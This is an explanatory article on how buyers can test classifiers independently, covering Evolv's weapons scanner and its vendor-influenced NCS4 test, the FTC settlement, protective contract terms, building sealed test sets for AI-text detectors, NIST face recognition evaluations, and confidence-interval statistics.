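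IPVM gives the overall detection rate for knives as 53 percent. A simple count from 24 passes cannot produce that figure, because 12 detections would be 50 percent and 13 would be 54. IPVM may have averaged the rates for different knives or counted a different set of passes. A buyer with item-level results could work out which.

The handgun result also combines easier and harder trials. IPVM reports a 92 percent detection rate for the smallest pistols, along with an evaluator's note that the rate had been 100 percent before the testers added "additional rigors". The rate in the harder trials must therefore have been below 92 percent. For example, if the scanner had detected the gun on all 15 easy passes and 8 of 10 hard ones, it would have scored 92 percent overall but 80 percent on the hard ones.

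The scanner scored 2.84 out of 3 despite missing so many knives because weapons detection accounted for only some of the 41 areas the evaluators rated. They also rated whether users could see the settings and whether a tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection. IPVM says the connection icon counted as much as knife detection. If the overall score was a plain average of the 41 ratings, a scanner that detected no knives would still have scored about 2.81.

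*NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes more than 1,000 pages of documents that IPVM obtained on how this came about. A draft agreement names Evolv as the test's "sponsor" at a fixed price, which two of IPVM's sources put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the test criteria, and Evolv wrote the first draft and revised it until the day before the test. NCS4 usually specified the detection rate a product had to reach, but Evolv's criteria specified none for knives.

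Evolv then took part in months of revisions, over at least 14 drafts. An Evolv employee deleted the score of 1.3 and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". An Evolv executive changed "will" to "may" in a statement that umbrellas and similar items will cause false alerts. The testers had not tried laptops, although schools were among Evolv's main customers and struggled with false alarms from them.

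NCS4 denied that it had let Evolv edit the report directly. It said the tracked changes were a way to collect feedback, that it had not altered any ratings, and that the evaluators approved all changes to their comments. NCS4 rejected at least one request, from Evolv's marketing chief, to delete a low score. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to scores, which is hard to reconcile with that request.

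Evolv disclosed some of its influence in a press release, which said the company had developed the criteria "in cooperation with" NCS4. NCS4's webpage for its testing program, *Operational Exercise*, now describes the tests as a service to vendors, who help define the criteria and review the draft. IPVM says NCS4 added the description of the tests as a service only after IPVM asked about payment.

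The test had several strengths. The evaluators were experienced security professionals whom Evolv did not choose. They tried the scanner outdoors on a cold night with the stadium's usual staff, and they recorded the failures. The published report made the results misleading by averaging those failures with trivial successes and leaving out the details.

NCS4 told IPVM that its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities", because the tests lacked the necessary controls, but Evolv had advertised the result as validation.

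Evolv did not dispute the contents of the longer report. It argued that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting weapons past its scanners, and said that it informed customers privately. That risk is a good reason not to publish which weapons the scanner misses, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall detection rate for knives, which would help an attacker much less. It also does not explain why Evolv promoted a favorable average from the same test.

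Private access to the full report was also limited. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* page offers it, under a nondisclosure agreement, to "qualified security professionals" who are directly responsible for deploying the scanner. The school district in Columbus, where NCS4 ran the test, bought scanners without receiving the report, according to the television station WCNC.

### The settlement with Evolv

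In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about the scanner. It also alleged that Evolv had called the NCS4 test independent without revealing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative results and sponsored luncheons. According to Ferguson, the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, but at higher settings its false-positive rate rose to as much as 50 percent. The 50 percent rate came from a school that, according to the FTC's news release, had raised the sensitivity after the scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student used to stab another.

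A federal court approved the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows Evolv to make statements about accuracy or test results if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Some accounts overstate the settlement's effect, including one from EFF, a digital rights group, which wrote that the company could no longer make such statements. A buyer can still ask Evolv for a detection rate and should expect to see evidence for it.

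Evolv admitted no wrongdoing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports that its interim chief executive said the case was about past marketing and the FTC had not disputed the scanner's basic effectiveness. He was right that the charges concerned advertising, and the settlement didn't require Evolv to withdraw or change the scanner. But the FTC argued that the advertising was deceptive partly because the scanner had missed weapons, so the settlement is not an endorsement of the scanner's effectiveness.

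### Who should run the test

There is a serious argument for letting vendors test their own products. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, notes that insiders have better access to the relevant material and currently have more mature methods than outside evaluators. Vendors also know which inputs have caused trouble and can test unreleased versions. The agency also reports a warning from industry that companies may examine themselves less thoroughly if they have to publish what they find.

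The NTIA concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more forgiving of their own products. What a vendor knows about its product helps a buyer only if the vendor reports it. Evolv had detailed evidence that its scanner was weak at detecting knives, but the public received only an average.

Hiring an outside organization doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the vendor sets the criteria and influences the report. Payment alone is less serious, since somebody has to pay for testing. A vendor could pay a laboratory a fixed fee in advance, let it choose the test items, and agree that the laboratory will publish the results whatever they are. The laboratory might still hope for repeat business, so its report should disclose the fee.

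The word "independent" needs checking too. The FTC's news release attributes the 53 percent figure for Workado's detector to "independent testing", but the testers were the students who had built the model. They were independent of Workado, had no subscriptions to sell, and published results that made their own model look bad. Their test was more useful to a buyer than NCS4's public report, even though NCS4 had not built the product it was testing.

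Outsiders can have their own motives, as Haselton did, and IPVM has a long-running dispute with Evolv over disclosure. Haselton's alphabetical sample helped guard against bias. IPVM published documents along with replies from Evolv and NCS4, so readers can compare its accusations with the evidence.

Customers can also run trials, although a trial in everyday use can't measure everything they need to know. EFF reports that New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway in 2024, recorded 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, and recovered 12 knives and no guns. If the scanners raised the alarm for all 12 knives, about one alarm in eleven was correct, and the false-positive rate was about 4 percent. As with the Metropolitan Police's alerts, the sensitivity can't be calculated from these figures. To measure it, the city would have had to send testers through with weapons and count the misses.

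The best arrangement uses the vendor's knowledge without giving the vendor control of the test. The vendor can suggest difficult cases and check that the testers have set up the product properly. The buyer or an outside tester then chooses the test items, keeps them secret until the test, and writes the report.

### Contract terms that protect testing

A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, notes that Evolv's multi-year scanner contracts with schools gave the schools no right to cancel. A school that found a problem after installation and left early could still owe all the remaining fees.

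The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying. The order doesn't explain this exception. Presumably the FTC thought these schools had had a chance to judge the product. Yet in a month of ordinary use, they could have learned a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about missed weapons. A pilot should include test items with known answers. Otherwise the buyer may no longer be able to plead ignorance, even though it hasn't learned what it needed to know.

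The following terms would secure a right to test and to publish:

1. The contract states the performance claim in full, with the measure, type of input, settings and version. Advertising can change: Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, found that Evolv's promise of "weapons-free zones" became "safe zones" and then "safer zones" in a little over a year.
2. The buyer may test the product before paying in full and at any time afterwards, with items of its own choosing and without warning the vendor. It may use outside testers and give them the access they need.
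3. The vendor announces changes to the model or its default settings in advance, and the buyer may repeat the test after each change.
4. The buyer may publish its method, the number of items and exclusions, and the error rates. A security exception can cover details that would help an attacker, such as which weapons the scanner missed, but not the overall results.
5. The vendor may read the draft report and point out factual errors by a fixed date, but it has no power to approve or delay publication. The report includes its comments as a separate statement.
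6. If the product falls short of the stated performance by more than an agreed margin, the buyer may cancel and owes no further fees.
7. These terms override any conflicting nondisclosure agreement or online terms of use. Software licenses sometimes forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent, and an employee could accept such a ban by clicking through a login page.

Public bodies need the fourth term as much as companies do. Journalists from NBC Chicago and a Columbus television station later asked the University of Southern Mississippi for the 52-page report it had given IPVM. 10TV's *Investigation finds next-gen weapons detection systems used by schools, stadiums may miss* reports that the university refused both requests and told the Columbus station that the earlier release had been a mistake.

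## Building a test the vendor has not seen

A contract can give a buyer the right to test a classifier, but someone still has to make the test. Take a school that wants to check a detector of AI-written essays before renewing its subscription. It needs several hundred essays whose authorship it knows for certain and which the vendor has had no chance to study. The school should work in this order:

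1. Define the population, meaning all the inputs the classifier will meet in use.
2. Write down a rule for drawing test items from it.
3. Have the vendor freeze the version under test, then collect the items.
4. Label the items without the help of any classifier.
5. Remove names, metadata and other clues.
6. Seal the labels by publishing a fingerprint of the file that contains them.
7. Run the classifier and score it once.

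The order matters. A teacher who labels essays after seeing the detector's verdicts, for example, may come to agree with some of its mistakes.

### Which essays, and how to choose them

The school starts by describing the essays it will submit: the subjects, the pupils' ages, the usual length, and how many pupils are writing in a second language. It also has to decide what "AI-written" means. A chatbot may have written the whole essay from a one-line prompt, imitated the pupil's earlier work, or polished a draft that the pupil wrote. The type of model matters too. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5 percent of text from models trained to act as assistants but only 9.2 percent of text from the raw models they were made from.

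The simplest rule for choosing the essays is to number all those that fit the description and let a random-number generator pick 300. If the school records the generator's starting value, the vendor can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped an essay. Asking teachers to send essays they have at hand is easier, but they will tend to send the ones they remember, which are unusually good or unusually suspicious. Hand-picked difficult cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they belong in a separate test, because a score on them is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary use.

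Random sampling works poorly for the AI-written essays because they may be rare and the school has no list of them to draw from. The school has to produce them by giving its own assignments to the chatbots its pupils use, with the kinds of prompts its pupils write.

The school can then choose how many of each kind to include. Equal numbers are convenient, but they distort any measure that depends on the mix. The detector in the first section's example has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. On 300 AI essays and 300 human ones, it would flag 240 and 15, for a precision of 94 percent. To find the precision in real use, the school has to put the true share of AI essays back in:

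precision = (share × sensitivity) / (share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × false-positive rate)

If one essay in ten is AI-written, a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate has a precision of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. A balanced test gives good estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but the school shouldn't quote its precision or accuracy without correcting for the actual share of AI-written essays.

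### Freezing the version, then collecting

The school asks the vendor which version is on sale and when it was completed. It then tests only on essays written after that date, because the vendor cannot have trained that version on them. Older unpublished essays are a weaker substitute because the vendor may already have copies, for instance if the school has used the vendor's plagiarism checker.

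Freezing also stops the vendor from correcting individual mistakes partway through, as N2H2 appears to have done with BESS. Some online services change too often to freeze, so the school should run the whole test of such a service in one day and save any version number returned with the verdicts.

Testing an AI-text detector requires essays known to be written by humans, but since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nobody can be sure that a new essay written at home is free of AI text. An essay from 2015 is safely human, but the detector's makers may have trained on it, and pupils may write differently now. A school can get new essays that are certainly human by having pupils write them under supervision, on computers without internet access. These essays will probably be shorter and rougher than homework, so the school might also test some old coursework and report the false-positive rate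 for each set separately.

### Labels that do not come from a classifier

The best labels come from knowing how an item was made. A tester who carries a knife through a scanner knows the correct label, as does a teacher who watched a pupil write. If nobody was watching, documents or physical evidence can help, such as an article's publication date or a biopsy for a suspicious scan. As a last resort, at least two people should label each item separately, without seeing the classifier's output, and a third should settle disagreements. The report should include how often the first two disagreed, because a classifier can't be expected to match labels that people can't agree on.

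Using a trusted detector to label the essays saves time, but the test then measures only how well the two detectors agree. If the trusted detector is wrong about 5 percent of the essays, a perfect product will score 95 percent, and a product that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100 percent.

Real detectors can disagree by much more than that. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii et al. had a chatbot rewrite 336 abstracts of recent research papers. Pangram flagged 80 percent of the rewritten versions, while a competing detector, GPTZero, flagged 49 percent. If either detector's results had been used as the correct labels, the other would have scored poorly, regardless of which was right.

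### Removing clues

A filename like "chatgpt_017.docx" reveals the essay's label, much as revealing filenames helped BAIR. The author field and creation date can also reveal it, as can the order of the files if all the human essays come first. The school should paste every essay into the same template, give it a random number and shuffle the files. Removing pupils' names also protects their privacy, since the essays may go to an outside company.

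Clues in the text itself are harder to spot. When the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, it removed titles and headings from the passages so that the detectors would have to judge the prose. GPT-5.5, one of the AI models used to write passages for the test, wrote about one and a half times the requested length. Epoch AI cut the long passages at the end of a sentence, but then only GPT-5.5's passages ended mid-thought, so it removed the last sentences of other passages too.

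*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a larger test that may still contain a clue of this kind. Half of its human passages come from novels published before 2000, and some of those samples contain no full stops. The human novel passages average a reading level of grade 45 on a standard formula based partly on sentence length, compared with about grade 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A program that only looked for full stops could identify some of the human passages. There is no evidence that any detector did this, but the novels may have been an easier test than they appear.

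Testers can also remove too much. If pupils normally submit essays with headings and reference lists, a test that strips these out won't show how well the detector handles them. Testers mainly need to treat human and AI items the same way.

### Sealing the labels

Before the test, the school puts the labels in a file and calculates its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The school sends the hash to the vendor and posts it somewhere with a visible date. After the test, the school releases the file, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the school has changed even one label, the new hash will not match the posted one.

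The file should also contain a long random string. Without one, a vendor might be able to work out the labels from the fingerprint by trial and error. Twenty yes-or-no labels have only 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds.

A hash does not guarantee that the labels are correct. A dishonest tester could also hash several versions of the labels and later reveal the most convenient one, so the school should announce a single hash in advance. The school could instead leave the file with a lawyer or another school, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds it. A tester who wants to reuse the items can show the file to an auditor in confidence instead of publishing it.

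### Scoring once

The sealed file is also a good place for the scoring rules, which should state the threshold and how to count refusals, failed uploads and answers such as "mixed". Pangram and GPTZero sometimes judge a text to be part human and part AI, and Epoch AI counted that as a miss when AI had written the whole passage. On Epoch AI's hardest material, Pangram missed 10.1 percent by that rule, but would have missed 6.1 percent if "mixed" had counted as a detection. Either rule is defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make the product look better or worse.

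Technical problems are a fair reason to repeat part of a run. Two of Epoch AI's passages failed in a batch upload, so the group scored them again by hand. A short trial run with items outside the test will catch most of these problems.

A school that wants to choose its own threshold can divide the essays randomly in two, pick the threshold on one half and report the score on the other.

### Who holds the test items

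Buyers and testers can arrange access to the items and the software in three main ways.

| | Buyer sends items to the vendor's service | Vendor gives software to a tester | Public test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the items | The vendor, without the labels | Only the tester | Everyone |
| What the test covers | The service that customers use | The submitted software, which may differ from the product | Whatever version someone chooses to run |
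| Reusing the items | Risky, because the vendor may keep them | Possible, if the tester limits submissions | Easy, but good scores mean less each year |
| Main cost | Making new items each time | Computers, staff and the vendor's cooperation | Almost none |

For most buyers, sending items to the vendor's service is the only practical choice. This tests everything that customers rely on, including the code that prepares the text, but the vendor receives the items and could label them to train its next version. The vendor may also notice the test, though the school can make that less likely by using an ordinary account and mixing the test essays with its normal submissions.

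Public test sets are best for ruling products out. A detector that does badly on well-known examples is unlikely to do better on the school's essays, but one that does well may have trained on those examples. A new test can have the same problem once it is published. Epoch AI put its data in an open repository so others can check its work, but detector makers can now train on those passages.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, uses the remaining arrangement for face recognition. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025, the agency has split its former Face Recognition Vendor Test into one program for identifying people and another for analyzing images. Both run continuously, without deadlines. The identification program has a "1:1" test, in which software decides whether two photos show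 the same person, and a "1:N" test, in which it searches a database for a face.

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) instructs developers entering a related test to sign an agreement, adapt their software to NIST's published interface, run it through a validation package, and send an encrypted copy. NIST then runs the software on its own computers. NIST uses image collections that researchers have not seen, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

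The program's rules block several ways to get a misleading score. NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the test data or contact a server (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). If NIST catches software trying to open a connection, it will stop all tests for that organization and delete the organization's reports. NIST uses the validation images only to check that the software gives the same output at NIST as it did for its developer.

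Developers cannot hide a bad result. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the agency publishes all results with the developer's name, and developers may withdraw unnoticed only before NIST receives their software.

But under the same agreement, a submission does not have to be commercially available. A vendor could therefore submit a slower or more expensive version than the one it sells, and advertise the result. A buyer should ask whether the version tested is the version for sale. NIST's score also doesn't reflect the buyer's cameras, the threshold its staff choose, or what they do with a match.

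Vendors can also choose which of NIST's many results to advertise. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports that Paravision promoted its new software in July 2025 with error reductions ranging from 6.9 to 66.6 percent, depending on the scenario. An airport and a police force would need to look at different scenarios in NIST's own report.

The program is still changing. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes new 1:1 results from September 2026. A month later, NIST began requiring newcomers to the 1:N test to reach a minimum accuracy in the 1:1 test first, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

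### How repeated scoring wears out a test

Keeping the items secret is not enough if developers can submit again and again, because they learn something about the answers from each score. Luck also inflates the best of many test scores, just as it does in tuning. If 100 programs guess at random on 100 items, half of them positive, their scores will average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will typically be about 62 percent, or about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

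A developer who learns all 100 scores can do better still. They can reverse every answer from the programs that scored below 50 percent, which makes each set of answers right at least half the time, and then take a majority vote on each item. The vote will be right on about 79 of the same 100 items, even though the developer has never seen a label.

Choosing the version of a detector that scores best on a test inflates the reported accuracy, though less so on larger tests. If a vendor has 20 versions that are all truly 90 percent accurate, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 92.5 percent on a test of 500 items. Versions of one product usually share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller in practice.

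Using more items greatly reduces the effect of luck. On 10,000 items, the best of the 100 guessing programs would score only about 51 percent. Testers can also limit the number of attempts. NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, and Grother and colleagues say this is partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test data. At that rate, a developer would need 33 years to make 100 attempts. But many developers take part, and the one with the top score has probably had some luck.

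A tester can also reveal less, such as by telling vendors only whether they passed. This makes it harder to tune a product to the test, but it also gives honest developers less help in improving their products. Test items eventually need replacing. NIST closed its face tests for several weeks in 2025, until September 8, partly to introduce new datasets.

A school that shows the vendor which essays the detector got wrong may get a better product, but it will need to write new essays for the next test. It could also hold back a third of its essays from the start and use them only to check the vendor's improvements.

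### Two independent tests of AI-text detectors

Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and a free one. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from public collections: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The table gives the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag. Each range spans the results for the four AI models.

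| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector, trained on text from the much older GPT-2, caught nearly all the AI passages only because it flagged nearly everything.

The study's headline results are better than these because, for those results, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best for each detector and type of text, using the same passages they then scored it on. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels. With these tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.4 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4 in any category. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it missed 37.3 percent of them. Jabarian and Imas acknowledge that the tuning lets each detector perform at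 its best. A buyer is unlikely to do as well, because it would have to know in advance which threshold suits each type of text.

They also suggest comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales by choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate, adjusting each detector to meet it, and counting how many AI texts each one misses. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 percent without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

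Epoch AI used fewer passages but tried harder to fool the detectors. Its human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. An AI agent chose the authors and extracted the passages, but the labels came from publication dates, so they did not depend on the agent's judgment.

For each author, three AI models read five passages and wrote something new in the same style. The same models then wrote on the same topics from a basic prompt with no style instructions. Because the topics matched, a difference in detection could be attributed to the imitation rather than the subject. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict and recorded the version tested, which was the one available in June 2026.

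| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, basic prompt, of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitated style, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitated scientific passages missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Vendors advertise false-positive rates below 1 percent, according to Karr and colleagues. Pangram and GPTZero stayed below that rate overall in both studies, although GPTZero flagged 2.4 percent of human-written Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test. Originality.ai's rate was below 1 percent in 2025 but not in Epoch AI's test. An earlier test by the Authors Guild had found Originality.ai reliable on human writing, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

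In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about a tenth of the fiction passages. Jabarian and Imas found a false positive rate of only 0.25 percent for novels. Their novels were much older, and they used a different version of the detector and a different threshold, so it's impossible to tell which difference explains the gap. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to a publisher of new short stories.

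High sensitivity was less dependable. All three detectors caught nearly everything that AI wrote from a basic prompt, but they missed about a quarter of the AI imitations of scientific writing. A pupil could try the same method by giving an AI five old essays to imitate.

Neither study used school essays. The human texts were publicly available, so the detectors' makers may have trained on some of them. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its 495 human passages are less informative than 495 passages by different people. It also tested only one method of evasion, and some of its most striking percentages come from groups of 33 passages, which are too few for precise estimates.

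### Can a school use the verdicts?

In their August 2026 paper, Karr and colleagues argue that detector scores alone should not count as evidence of misconduct. They collected 642 abstracts of research papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent.

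The recent flags may be correct, since some of the researchers had probably used AI, so Karr and colleagues rightly avoid calling them false positives. But the flags could also be errors caused by changes in academic writing, or the detectors may do unusually well on old abstracts because their makers trained on them. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts and 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts. Without knowing how the abstracts were written, nobody can say how much of that gap is due to theologians using more AI.

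Karr and colleagues also had a chatbot rewrite the abstracts. When the chatbot saw only the original abstract and had to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the rewritten older abstracts and 80 percent of the rewritten recent ones. They treat this as a stand-in for permitted editing and conclude that detectors punish honest writers. That goes a little too far, because the prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, which many schools would not allow. The 80 percent would be the detector's sensitivity under a rule against AI rewriting, but an error rate under a rule that allows it.

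The paper's results on evasion depend less on such definitions. After Undetectable AI, a program designed to disguise AI text, had altered the rewritten abstracts, the two detectors flagged 4 percent of them or fewer. But in Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram had performed well on text disguised by a similar program, StealthGPT. A claim that a detector resists disguised text is therefore supported only for the programs its testers tried. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense, so some of them may have been useless to someone trying to cheat.

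A school that lets pupils polish their essays with AI should include polished essays in its test as a separate group. Suppose that out of 1,000 essays, pupils write 700 without help and 200 with permitted polishing, and AI writes the other 100. If Pangram did as well as on the old abstracts, it would flag none of the 700. At its rates for recent abstracts, it would flag about 160 of the polished essays and 97 of the AI-written ones. About 62 percent of the flagged essays would then be within the school's rules, even though the detector had a false-positive rate of zero on unaided writing. School essays may give different rates, and light grammar correction would probably trigger fewer flags than a full rewrite.

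## How many test items are needed and what the result allows one to say

A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written essays will seldom flag exactly five in a test of 100. If many schools each tested it on 100 such essays picked at random, about 97 percent of them would count between one and nine false positives. One school might report a rate of 1 percent and another 9 percent for the same product, without either making a mistake. A tester can reduce this variation, called sampling error, by using more items, and can calculate how large it is likely to be.

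### From a score to a range

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all the similar questions testers could have asked. The second figure is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A school needs the second figure because the essays it submits will be different from those in the test. NIST wrote the report for language models, but the distinction applies to any classifier.

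Testers usually express the uncertainty in a measured error rate using the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of test items the classifier got wrong and n is the number of items. The range from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it is a 95 percent confidence interval. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95 percent of their intervals should contain the true rate.

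This formula breaks down when a classifier makes no errors. The standard error is then zero, as if 20 correct answers had proved the product perfect. It is also too optimistic in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, gives in full:

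limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95 percent confidence (z = 1.96), five errors in 100 items put the limits on the error rate at 2.2 and 11.2 percent. For 20 errors in 400 items, the limits are 3.3 and 7.6 percent, so testing four times as many items makes the interval about half as wide.

The interval accounts only for chance in which items were drawn. If the labels are wrong or the answers have leaked, a large test will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

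### Refuting a claim takes fewer items than confirming it

Haselton gives the example of a filter that its maker calls 99 percent accurate. Testers find 30 blocked sites, 15 of them blocked by mistake. He says the true share of mistakes could be from 30 to 70 percent, and the Wilson formula gives a similar range of 33 to 67 percent. Either range is too wide for ranking filters, but it rules out the maker's claim. If only 1 percent of blocks were mistakes, fewer than one in a billion billion samples of 30 would contain at least 15 mistakes.

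Even two mistakes in 30 would be strong evidence against the claim. A filter with a true error rate of 1 percent would make two or more mistakes only 3.6 percent of the time, and three or more only 0.3 percent of the time.

Confirming the same claim takes many more test items. Thirty correct answers in a row are weak evidence, because a classifier with a 5 percent error rate would produce them in about one test out of five. If the true error rate is 1 percent, the chance of getting n independent items right is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. A tester who sees no errors in 299 items can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent.

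| Claim to confirm (95% confidence) | Items needed if there are no errors | Items needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Quality Digest (2017) gives a shortcut, the rule of three: after n items with no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n.

The reliability and confidence percentages in such a statement are easy to confuse. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Binomial Distribution*, Collins (2010) correctly calculates that 29 trials without a failure show 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. But the report's summary swaps the figures and gives 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence, which would take 45 trials without a failure.

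### Several items from one source

These calculations assume that the test items are independent. Essays by the same pupil are not, because a detector that mistakes one for AI writing is more likely to mistake the others too.

Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages came from 99 authors, five from each, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them. If the passages are independent, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.6 percent, but if a detector always treats an author's five passages alike, the test effectively has 99 items and the limit is 3 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent.

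The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate it with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-group correlation

Here m is the number of items in each group. The correlation is 0 if items from the same group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if items from the same group always get the same result. The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect.

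| Within-author correlation | Design effect | Effective number of passages | Upper limit on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 495 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 99 | 3.0% |

Nobody can calculate the correlation for Pangram or GPTZero from this test, because neither had any false positives that could cluster. Originality.ai had 16 in fiction. If those came from only four or five of the 33 fiction writers, its correlation is high, and a cautious reader would assume something similar for the others.

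When a classifier makes some errors on a test, an evaluator can use the results to estimate how much grouping matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test of 2,500 questions, made up of 250 questions in ten languages each. Treating the ten versions of each question as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that, about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave an estimate about as precise as 700 independent ones would. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

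For a single classifier, a tester can replace n in the Wilson formula with the effective number, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes for surveys. However, correcting for grouping does not make the interval from a very small test reliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that the method Miller recommends also gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

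Repeated runs on the same item also form a group. Some products give different answers to the same input on different days, so a school might submit each of its 300 essays three times. This is a good way to measure consistency, but the sample is still 300 essays, not 900. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for repeated answers.

The school can avoid most of these complications by taking one essay from each pupil. If it has only 60 pupils, taking five essays from each is still better than taking one, but the school should report both the number of pupils and the number of essays.

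### Two detectors on the same essays

Products are easier to compare when they are tested on the same items. Suppose detector A misses 30 of 500 AI-written essays and detector B misses 45 of a different 500. Two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much about 7 percent of the time, so the difference could be luck.

Now suppose the buyer gave both detectors the same 500 essays, and both missed 25 of them. Then A alone missed 5 essays and B alone missed 20. If the detectors were equally good, an essay that only one of them missed would be as likely to be missed by A as by B, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 20 would occur only about once in 250 tests. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models question by question, which a buyer can't do if the vendors publish only their totals.

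### When positives are rare

Suppose a weapons scanner has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and one visitor in 1,000 carries a weapon.

| | Visitors | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 100 | 98 |
| Unarmed | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,096 |

Only 98 of the 2,096 alarms, or 4.7 percent, are correct. The scanner is wrong about 2 percent of armed visitors and 2 percent of unarmed visitors, but there are 999 unarmed visitors for every armed one, so unarmed visitors set off most of the alarms.

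The scanner may still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. Searching 2,096 bags to find 98 weapons may be reasonable, but a school that punished pupils based on these alarms would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

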